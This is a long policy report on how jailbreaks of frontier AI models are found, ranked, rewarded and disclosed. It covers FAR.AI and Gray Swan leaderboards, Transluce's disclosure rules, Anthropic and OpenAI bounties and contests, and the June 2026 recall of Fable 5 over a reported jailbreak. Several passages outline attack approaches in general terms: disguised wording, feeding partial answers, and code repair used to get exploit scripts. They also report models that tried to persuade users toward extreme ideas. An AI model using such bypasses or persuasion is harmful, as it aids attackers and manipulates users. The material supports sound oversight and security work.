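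An embargo hardly reduces this risk, because attackers can use the ranking for as long as the weaker models stay weak. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have taken more than a year to develop the strongest safeguards in the test. If FAR.AI had waited for SpaceXAI and Google to catch up, customers could not have compared the models in the meantime.

FAR.AI also published a minimum standard listing kinds of attack a model should withstand. It includes only attacks that developers can stop with defences their competitors already use and have described publicly, so a company that fails can't claim that nobody knows how to do better. FAR.AI suggests that governments require the standard when they buy AI systems, which would put more pressure on developers than a private report. However, outsiders can't rerun the tests without the material FAR.AI withholds.

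An earlier FAR.AI project gives mixed evidence on whether developers respond to findings. The group found that many models would try to persuade simulated users of extreme ideas without any jailbreak, and it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, later models from all three companies made far fewer attempts. But Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that Gemini 3 Pro had got worse, while the GPT and Claude models now almost never complied on extreme topics. Google had been warned too, so a warning evidently does not guarantee a lasting fix. The earlier improvement may also have had causes other than the warning.

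Two companies now publish their own rankings. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. Like FAR.AI, Gray Swan keeps its test items private. In November it estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan has a clearer conflict of interest than FAR.AI because OpenAI uses its commercial platform.

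In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also measures whether models still answer harmless requests. FAR.AI counts only successful attacks, so a model that refused every request would rank first on its leaderboard.

### Private reports to SpaceXAI and Google

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (then xAI) in October 2025 and got only an automated reply. He had used the right channel, since the company's bounty programme excludes problems with the model itself and directs people to the safety email address he wrote to.

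Barton-Cooper and Gleave include no comment from the company, which may have acted on the email without telling him. FAR.AI's tests nine months later don't show whether it did. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3, so SpaceXAI had improved something, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four fields.

The two writers also tried the reporting tools in Google's products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe, with no acknowledgement, or fill in a legal complaint form, with no guarantee of action. Neither tool lets users describe the method that produced the answer, which Google would need to know to block the attack.

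Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has personal contacts at many developers, and he and Barton-Cooper have needed such contacts to get findings to the right teams. Gleave says the companies listen to FAR.AI. He also says they dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee they will act on any particular finding.

This is only one side's account, and a developer may be right to dispute a rating, since a testing group gets more attention for a severe finding than for a minor one. But the developer also decides the dispute and has its own reason to prefer a low rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue partly on these grounds for an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, and against bounty contracts that forbid researchers to publish.

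### Transluce's disclosure rules

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, generally allows no more than 60 days between telling a developer about a security vulnerability in a public system and publishing it. Transluce may publish sooner, but it will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. By comparison, CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's researchers gave OpenAI 90 days in 2023. Transluce can't force a developer to respond, but the limit protects the public from indefinite secrecy.

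Transluce applies the limit only to security vulnerabilities, which it defines narrowly. A flaw qualifies only if it is reproducible and clearly undesirable, gives malicious people meaningful help towards near-term harm, and has a feasible, specific technical fix. Transluce excludes most weaknesses in safeguards and includes only the most severe, such as universal jailbreaks and those that unlock dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology.

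Everything else is a behavioural flaw, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech or a bad response to a user in a mental health crisis. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these flaws before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect people or merely stop them from choosing a safer product. This approach is sensible for flattery, since a criminal gains little from knowing that a chatbot flatters its users.

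Universal jailbreaks fit awkwardly into this scheme. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities, but it also requires that such vulnerabilities have a feasible fix, and AISI published its attack on classifiers partly because no single patch would remove the weakness. A strict reading would put the hardest jailbreaks to fix in the behavioural group, where the developer might get no notice and Transluce would have no deadline for publishing. Transluce probably doesn't intend this, since it names universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but a developer could reasonably ask which rule applies.

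Transluce may withhold details if disclosing them would do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models. It may also keep some attack prompts from the developer so that it can check whether a fix covers the whole weakness or only the examples in its report. If a flaw may affect other companies' models, Transluce may warn those companies too.

Transluce may give no notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to offer legal protection, and it means Transluce doesn't have to alert a company that might sue. But the exception could be broad, since many AI vendors have no channel for reporting flaws and several large developers exclude jailbreaks from theirs. If Transluce published without notice, those companies' users, who had no say in the disclosure policy,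 would be exposed to the flaw before anyone had tried to fix it. The rule on hazardous details limits this harm, because Transluce could announce that a safeguard fails without explaining how.

### AEF-1 and the effect of an NDA

Transluce wrote its responsible disclosure policy to meet Requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI. Under that requirement, evaluators must publish such a policy and follow it. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the group founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the network of testers that issued the standard in December 2025.

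The rest of AEF-1 deals mostly with independence. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, says it applies these rules by choosing its own methods, controlling its analysis, disclosing its funding and accepting no payment that depends on results. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

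An NDA can still override most of Transluce's policy. Suppose Transluce finds a universal jailbreak in a model that a developer has let it test before release. The 60-day limit does not apply, because it covers only public systems. It could apply after launch, unless a binding agreement prevents Transluce from following the policy. In that case, Transluce promises only to try to follow the spirit of the policy within the agreement's terms.

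If Transluce signed a contract like the stricter of OpenAI's two excerpts, it could not publish the jailbreak without OpenAI's consent, and probably could not warn a competitor whose model had the same weakness. It could test the public version for the same jailbreak, and the looser excerpt would let researchers write about that version. But Transluce would struggle to prove that it had not used what it learned in confidence.

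AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it, closes part of this gap, because a developer could not use its right of review to hide the fact that a safeguard had failed. The developer could still argue that the details are sensitive, and would often be right about a working jailbreak. Transluce considers its policy consistent with requirement 5.4 even though the policy makes an exception for NDAs, so the standard apparently allows a tester to sign a contract that blocks disclosure. A tester that refused such a contract could still publish but would lose its early access.

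Testers have therefore asked the companies to change the contracts. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), more than 100 people, including Gleave and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, called for narrower NDAs for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories would let companies redact findings only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. A time limit would matter most for jailbreaks, because companies could otherwise cite security to keep them secret indefinitely. The signatories also want protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

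Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. He points out that a co-author of a Transluce report on the mental-health behaviour of several models, including GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI. The consulting work doesn't show that the report was biased, but readers should know about it, and a longer look-back period would reveal such cases.

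Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. The protection from retaliation demanded in the letter would be hard to enforce here, because a company can stop inviting a tester without giving a reason.

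## Bug bounties and prize competitions at Anthropic and OpenAI

FAR.AI and Transluce can negotiate with developers over access and publication, but a person who finds a jailbreak while working alone has to accept whatever terms a company offers, and until recently few companies offered any. In August 2024, Anthropic advertised rewards for universal jailbreaks. It was already running an invitation-only programme for its released models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated the novelty when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. OpenAI started its own bounty for jailbreaks in July 2025. Both companies have since raised their rewards, and both require the people they accept to sign an NDA.

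### Anthropic's private bounty

In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk fields such as cyberattacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties, helped to run the programme. Applicants needed experience in AI security or a record of finding jailbreaks. Anthropic planned to start with invited researchers, so that it could refine its procedures and answer submissions promptly, and to open the programme more widely later.

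Participants attacked safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. Testing before release avoids much of the trouble over embargoes, because a flaw exposes no users and the developer can repair it before launch. The drawback for participants is that nobody outside the programme can check their results.

Anthropic gave participants ten harmful questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if a single method got detailed answers to all ten from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the prototype classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none of them succeeded. But the result showed only how well classifiers could work when they refused too much for everyday use, as this prototype did.

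The reward rose to $25,000 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited researchers to attack an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This time only jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons qualified. The round closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved its participants to a continuing programme that covered the new Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or other public forums, if the jailbreaks unlocked information about biological threats.

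By mid-2026 the top reward was $35,000 for getting answers to a fixed set of harmful questions about biology, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reward had more than doubled in two years, while the subject had narrowed. Researchers still had to apply, show relevant experience and sign an NDA, so Anthropic had not given this programme the wider access it planned in 2024. The company has an open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but doesn't pay for reports.

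### The public test of February 2025

Anthropic opened its classifiers to the public once, from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline because that participant had fed the model parts of an answer and had substantially changed the method for some questions. The other two got answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

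Two days into the test, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won the two prizes. Anthropic then chose to pay the other two people who passed all eight questions as well, which brought the total to $55,000. That averages about $15 per hour of participants' time, but 335 of the 339 participants received nothing.

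The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions to learn that. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and update the defences. The universal jailbreak found after five days shows that determined people could get past the updated classifiers, but a criminal without these advantages might need longer.

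The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that a corrected rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It also regraded the work of the two participants who had stopped one question short, and the number of winners stayed at four. The errors probably didn't decide the contest, but outsiders can judge this only because Anthropic published them.

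Anthropic later rebuilt the system. The old version checked requests and answers separately, so attackers could disguise an answer to look harmless without the request. The new version has a classifier that reads both together. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing, Anthropic added a lightweight detector that first screens every exchange using the model's internal calculations. It passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The final system increases computing by about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of use.

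The contest probably contributed to the redesign, but it is hard to tell how much. Some of the winning methods relied on disguised wording, one of the weaknesses the redesign was meant to remove. However, Anthropic attributes the redesign to further adversarial testing and does not single out the February entries, and its own testers might have found the same weakness without the contest.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

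OpenAI's first jailbreak bounty covered ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that, entered in an empty chat, made the model answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI invited some trusted testers and vetted other applicants. Testing was due to begin on 29 July.

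OpenAI ran a second round for GPT-5 with the same prizes. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) added the condition that the jailbreak must not trigger the company's moderation. This makes the test more realistic, since an attacker whose account is flagged may soon lose it. OpenAI asked for people with experience in attacking AI systems, in security, or in chemical and biological risk (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). It had already released GPT-5, so a successful entrant would have had a working jailbreak for a public product, unlike the participants in Anthropic's early rounds.

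In April 2026 OpenAI cut the number of questions to five. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding agent. The top prize stayed at $25,000. OpenAI dropped the separate $10,000 prize but could still make smaller awards for partial success. A single method had to work on fewer questions, but it may also have faced stronger safeguards, so the change doesn't show that the task became easier.

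On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the occasional rounds into a standing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 remained eligible until 27 July, and after that only GPT-5.6 was eligible. Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account and give their name, affiliation and experience. Those OpenAI accepts must sign an NDA. People can apply at any time, whereas someone who found a jailbreak between the earlier rounds would have had to wait for the next one or give up on being paid.

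| Programme | Top reward | Subject of the test | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | $15,000 | CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | $20,000 | Eight questions on chemical weapons | Anyone |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | CBRN weapons | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | $35,000 | Biology | Accepted applicants |
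| OpenAI, two rounds in 2025 | $25,000 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | $25,000 | Five questions on biology | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI, since July 2026 | $50,000 | Biology | Accepted applicants |

Because the subject is narrow, whoever found the universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks could not have claimed the $50,000. OpenAI's public safety bounty would not have paid either, since it excludes all jailbreaks.

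### Why most other companies don't pay

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI introduced one that month. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave still found only Anthropic and OpenAI offering a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes.

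The wider industry pays even less attention to the problem. Of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel and 48 (18%) mentioned AI. Jailbreaks came up only 11 times, eight of them as exclusions. Companies with a stated position on jailbreaks therefore usually excluded them, but the great majority had no stated position.

Piao and colleagues took their list of vendors from the market research firm Gartner, and it includes many firms that build applications on other companies' models. Such a firm may reasonably regard a jailbreak as the model maker's problem. The study also relied on public documents up to August 2025. Ten vendors ran private bounties whose scope the researchers could not see, and the study could easily have missed a programme like OpenAI's biology bounty.

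Google doubts that anyone can prevent jailbreaks completely, and it also objects that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". It will pay up to $20,000 for the most serious AI flaws, such as one that lets an outsider hijack another customer's assistant. The distinction is sensible in ordinary security, since a person who jailbreaks a chatbot hasn't attacked anyone else's account. But it fails for the jailbreaks that matter most, because one that helped someone make a chemical weapon could harm people outside the session.

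The infeasibility argument is also weaker than it looks, because a company that can't prevent every jailbreak can still use each new one to improve its classifiers. It can also limit a bounty to universal jailbreaks in a few dangerous fields, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. FAR.AI's ranking of four models put theirs above those of Google and SpaceXAI, which don't pay for jailbreaks.

Large rewards are affordable only when jailbreaks are rare, so the bounties shouldn't be credited with that result. If SpaceXAI had offered $50,000 for each of the 385 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's tester found in Grok 4.5, it would have owed over $19 million. A bounty on this scale makes sense for a company with weak safeguards only after it strengthens them or restricts the offer to the first finder.

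### Whether the payouts are too low

OpenAI's other bounties give some idea of how it values different flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI opened its safety bounty to the public. It covers leaks of the company's secrets, ways around account bans, and cases where an attacker's text hijacks someone's AI agent. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives the maximum payment as $7,500, less than a sixth of the current reward for a biology jailbreak.

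*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises this programme for paying only six rewards since July 2025, with a recent average of $250, the minimum. The start date is wrong. OpenAI launched the safety bounty on 25 March 2026, so it paid the six rewards within a few months. The error may come from confusion with the biology bounty, which opened in July 2025.

The $250 average is plausible. A few days after the launch, Quinn found two rewards averaging $500 on Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme. A later three-month average could equal the $250 minimum only if those two had dropped out of the calculation and every remaining reward was $250. If the other four all earned the minimum, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total, which is very little for a programme meant to find ways AI agents could cause material harm.

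It is less clear that OpenAI was being stingy. Its security bounty, which covers ordinary software flaws and then had a maximum of $100,000, had paid 417 rewards by the same date and was paying an average of about $591. Most reports to a bounty programme concern minor problems, so a low average tells us little unless we know what people reported. The forum post says OpenAI's systems were most likely mostly robust already. Its stronger complaint is that OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether payouts are low because the product is robust or because OpenAI is reluctant to pay.

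The post also objects to a rule that a flaw must be reproducible at least half the time, since a terrorist would need a jailbreak to work only once. But OpenAI applies the 50% figure to hijacked agents, and the programme excludes jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek, the top payment does require a consistently reproducible problem of high severity. The objection has some merit for hijacked agents, because even a hijack that works one time in ten could do great damage if the agent has access to thousands of people's email.

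In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary security flaws. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000. Exceptional ones can earn $100,000, as before, or up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). On average, the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled. OpenAI also added extra pay for high-quality reports and returning researchers, and applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for.

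The best security report is worth $172,000, more than three times as much as the best jailbreak. Piao and colleagues found a similar pattern across the industry. Of 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, nine paid more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, but none paid more than its highest rate for ordinary flaws. One explanation is that software bugs are easier to isolate and fix than jailbreaks. OpenAI values reliable demonstrations because they help engineers do both. Another is that a stolen customer database harms the company directly, while much of the harm from a jailbreak would fall on other people.

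Whether $50,000 is enough depends on the chance of winning it. None of the 183 people in Anthropic's first trial found a universal jailbreak in two months. A researcher who expects similar odds would be unwise to give up paid work for the bounty. Smaller, predictable payments for partial results would probably attract more serious effort, but OpenAI makes such payments only at its discretion. The rewards still compare well with 0DIN's, which stop at $15,000.

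### NDAs and hidden grading

Both companies restrict what participants can disclose. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms as forbidding participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". They found no end date for either rule. Embargoes in software security, by contrast, expire, and finders can privately warn other affected companies before then.

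NDAs do the most harm when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. It is unclear whether a finder who has signed one company's NDA may report the same jailbreak to a competitor. The company that bought the report can share it through the Frontier Model Forum, but the finder can't make it do so and may never learn whether it did. More people have an interest in hearing about a stronger jailbreak, but a sensible finder will also be more cautious about breaking the contract to disclose it.

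Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers much public explanation for these terms. Anthropic says it limits entry so that it can give participants timely feedback, but that reason doesn't apply to what they may publish afterwards. A company would understandably want secrecy before a fix, and even Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that. Anthropic also had a product to protect in its early rounds, because participants were testing unreleased safeguards. OpenAI did not have that reason for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5, which were already public.

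There are good reasons to withhold a jailbreak prompt for a long time, perhaps permanently, even after the developer has fixed the flaw. A variation may get past the fix, as Dropbox's researchers found with the attack on ChatGPT's training data, and the original may still work on another company's model. But these risks don't justify stopping the finder from revealing that a universal jailbreak existed and that the developer took three months to fix it, since such a ban mainly protects the company's reputation.

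Grading raises a similar problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the companies judge submissions by criteria applicants cannot see. Someone who thinks a company has underrated a jailbreak cannot show the evidence to anyone else.

In Anthropic's public test, the size of the prize depended on such a judgement. All four winners got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic counted only one as having a universal jailbreak, which carried a prize twice as large. Anthropic published an outline of its reasoning and paid the others anyway, so there is no sign that it treated anyone unfairly. In a private programme, outsiders would not have known about the borderline case.

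If developers published the exact questions they use for grading, an entrant could prepare a method that worked on those and little else. But they could describe what makes an answer dangerous without listing the questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want criteria detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and a right of appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish the number of such cases. Gleave's organisation might gain work from such a system, but OpenAI is one of its customers, so he also has something to lose by complaining.

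Some skilled people may already be staying away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where users objected to the NDA for the GPT-5.5 bounty and to having no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organisation about its faults. These objections are real, but a few comments don't show how many capable researchers have declined to apply. OpenAI could judge this better from the number and quality of its applicants, but it has published neither.

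Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and argue that a researcher who won't sign has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving CBRN weapons. This seems a little too strong for Anthropic. In 2024 it invited anyone to email it about safety problems in its current models, though an email address is a poor substitute for a programme with published terms. In 2025 it opened its route for jailbreaks already circulating online. According to the forum post, Anthropic promised on the form for that route to reply to successful submissions within seven days, but offered no money.

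### What open competitions reveal

Anthropic's February 2025 test was closer to a prize competition than to an ordinary bounty. It had a fixed period and a public task. Three days after it closed, the company published the number of participants, the hours they had spent, how many had passed every question and which general kinds of method had worked best, but not the winning prompts. Customers and other researchers learned roughly how much effort it took to defeat the classifiers, without attackers gaining much beyond what was already in the literature.

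The private rounds have produced much less public information. Anthropic reported on the first one, in which nobody succeeded. When it closed the May 2025 round, it announced the next programme without saying how many people had taken part or what they had found. OpenAI likewise announced its standing programme without giving results from the earlier rounds or saying whether anyone had won the $25,000. If companies publish results mainly when their defences hold, the public record will make safeguards look stronger than they are.

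Competitions can also compare defences, which a single company's bounty cannot do. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used their 2025 contest this way. Many moderate attempts are more useful for comparison than one brilliant jailbreak, because the failed attempts show which defences took more work to break. Attacks pooled in a competition do not automatically become a public resource, and Gray Swan trains its own products on the ones it collects.

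Open entry becomes harder to justify as models improve. Participants in February 2025 were trying to extract information about chemical weapons, and anyone who succeeded would have that information. Anthropic could accept that risk with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had already released, but inviting anyone to seek biological weapons advice from a much more capable model would be reckless. Vetting entrants makes sense in that case, but the figures Anthropic released in 2025 (entrants, hours, successes and days until the first success) would be just as safe to publish for a private round.

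## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

Participants in a private bounty program report what they find to the developer and agree not to tell anyone else. In June 2026 Amazon reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 to the US government, and about a day later nobody could use the model. Most of what outsiders know about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic and one expert Anthropic asked to read Amazon's report.

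### From release to recall

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. In the month before launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described Fable's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

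According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials and shared a report on how its researchers had got past the safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites several media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the alarm himself.

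At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. According to CNAS, researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Some of the callers may have only been passing on worries about Amazon's jailbreak.

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take both versions down. The Commerce Department's formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which are rules that keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot,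 so it cut off everyone, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Export controls are an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because the order did not bar American citizens from using the same technique. It ended access for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American citizens.

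Anthropic then sent senior technical staff to Washington. Willison relayed a report that they included Nicholas Carlini, who had attacked ChatGPT while at Google. On 26 June the government allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### What Amazon's researchers found

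Katie Moussouris, who formerly organised bug bounties at Microsoft, runs Luta Security, which advises on handling software flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asked her to review Amazon's report. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, and she described the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus some open-source code with known flaws and some new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it, and after several manual steps the researchers had scripts for testing the repairs. She thought this was not a bypass and that Fable 5 had done what it was built to do, because programmers who defend software need a model to find a bug, repair it and check the repair.

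Anthropic's own account is slightly less favourable to the company. On 12 June it mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. This code may be one of the scripts that Moussouris described, since the obvious way to test a repair is to try the attack again. But someone else could use the same script in a real attack. In July, Anthropic published a list of the cyber tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list includes exploit development, so by that standard the classifiers should have blocked at least one answer in Amazon's report.

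Moussouris is a well-qualified witness, but Anthropic picked her. In an interview in *The Atlantic*, quoted by Willison (2026), she said the company wasn't paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so she took some risk in criticising it. She and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the department to lift the controls. The other signatories hadn't read the report, so their letter is good evidence of how much defenders value the model but not of what Amazon found.

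Amazon has said little about the episode. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks because it is a large cloud provider, and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. An unnamed source told *Politico* that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Nolan found it unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 at the government's request or on its own initiative. If officials asked for the test, Amazon was acting somewhat as AISI does in Britain, and it would be natural to report the results to them. If they didn't, Amazon bypassed the developer and went to officials, even though it had other ways of reaching the developer.

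Amazon could have raised the problem with Anthropic privately instead of calling the White House. It is a major investor in Anthropic, and both companies had signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share jailbreaks privately. Neither Axios nor Anthropic says when Amazon warned Anthropic, or makes clear whether it did so before the call. The call came two days after the launch, so any earlier warning based on the public model gave Anthropic at most two days, compared with the three days that the Carnegie Mellon group gave in 2023. Amazon's investment makes a plot to damage Anthropic less plausible, though Amazon also develops models that compete with Claude.

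### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, an AI adviser at the White House, gave the government's version on X. He said that a "highly credible" partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the order. Other officials told *Politico* that the controls were a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have repaired the model or paused access.

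Anthropic's side says the government gave an ultimatum without explaining it. Its source told Axios that a national security threat was mentioned on the 1 p.m. call, but without details. The company complained that the written order also lacked details and that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. A source also told Nolan that the government had not mentioned a national security threat before giving the 90-minute deadline. That is hard to reconcile with the hours of talks that an official described to Axios, unless officials spent those hours asking for a withdrawal without explaining why. Anthropic has not responded in its published statements to the claim that Amodei refused.

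Anthropic had less choice that Friday than Sacks's description suggests. It could satisfy the government only by switching the model off, because it needed more than two weeks to train, test and deploy a new classifier. Whether Amodei should have switched it off depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was.

Anthropic's strongest evidence that the jailbreak was not very dangerous is its finding that other models could produce the same results, so an attacker did not need to jailbreak Fable 5 to get them. The company reports that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

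But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were already known or had been planted. An official told Axios that the government worried about Mythos because no other model had reached its level. Addressing that worry requires testing whether the same request would get Fable 5 to reveal difficult flaws that weaker models miss, which can't be done with easy examples. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, which is true of the examples it reviewed and may be true generally. Neither side has published a test on hard, undiscovered flaws, and the government doesn't seem to have had one when it issued the order.

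The government may have had other reasons. *Semafor* reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but the publication could not establish why they suspected this. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Earlier in the year, in a separate dispute, the administration had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the same administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

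Anthropic warned that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would stop the release of new models altogether. A case the following month supports this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol became publicly available in July after Washington lifted its restrictions on access, and AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of it within hours, according to *Policy Pulse*. A universal jailbreak is worse than the narrow one Anthropic admits to, yet GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on the market, so the severity of the jailbreak doesn't explain why only Anthropic's model went offline. Officials may have learned from June that a jailbreak alone is a poor reason for a recall, or they may have trusted OpenAI more.

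The order might also discourage AI companies from being transparent with the government, according to Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A company researcher who writes a frank report about a partner's model now has to consider that all the model's users can lose access to it if the report reaches an official.

### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic worked with the government on the classifier that fixed the flaw. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the answer may contain information too vague to help an attacker.

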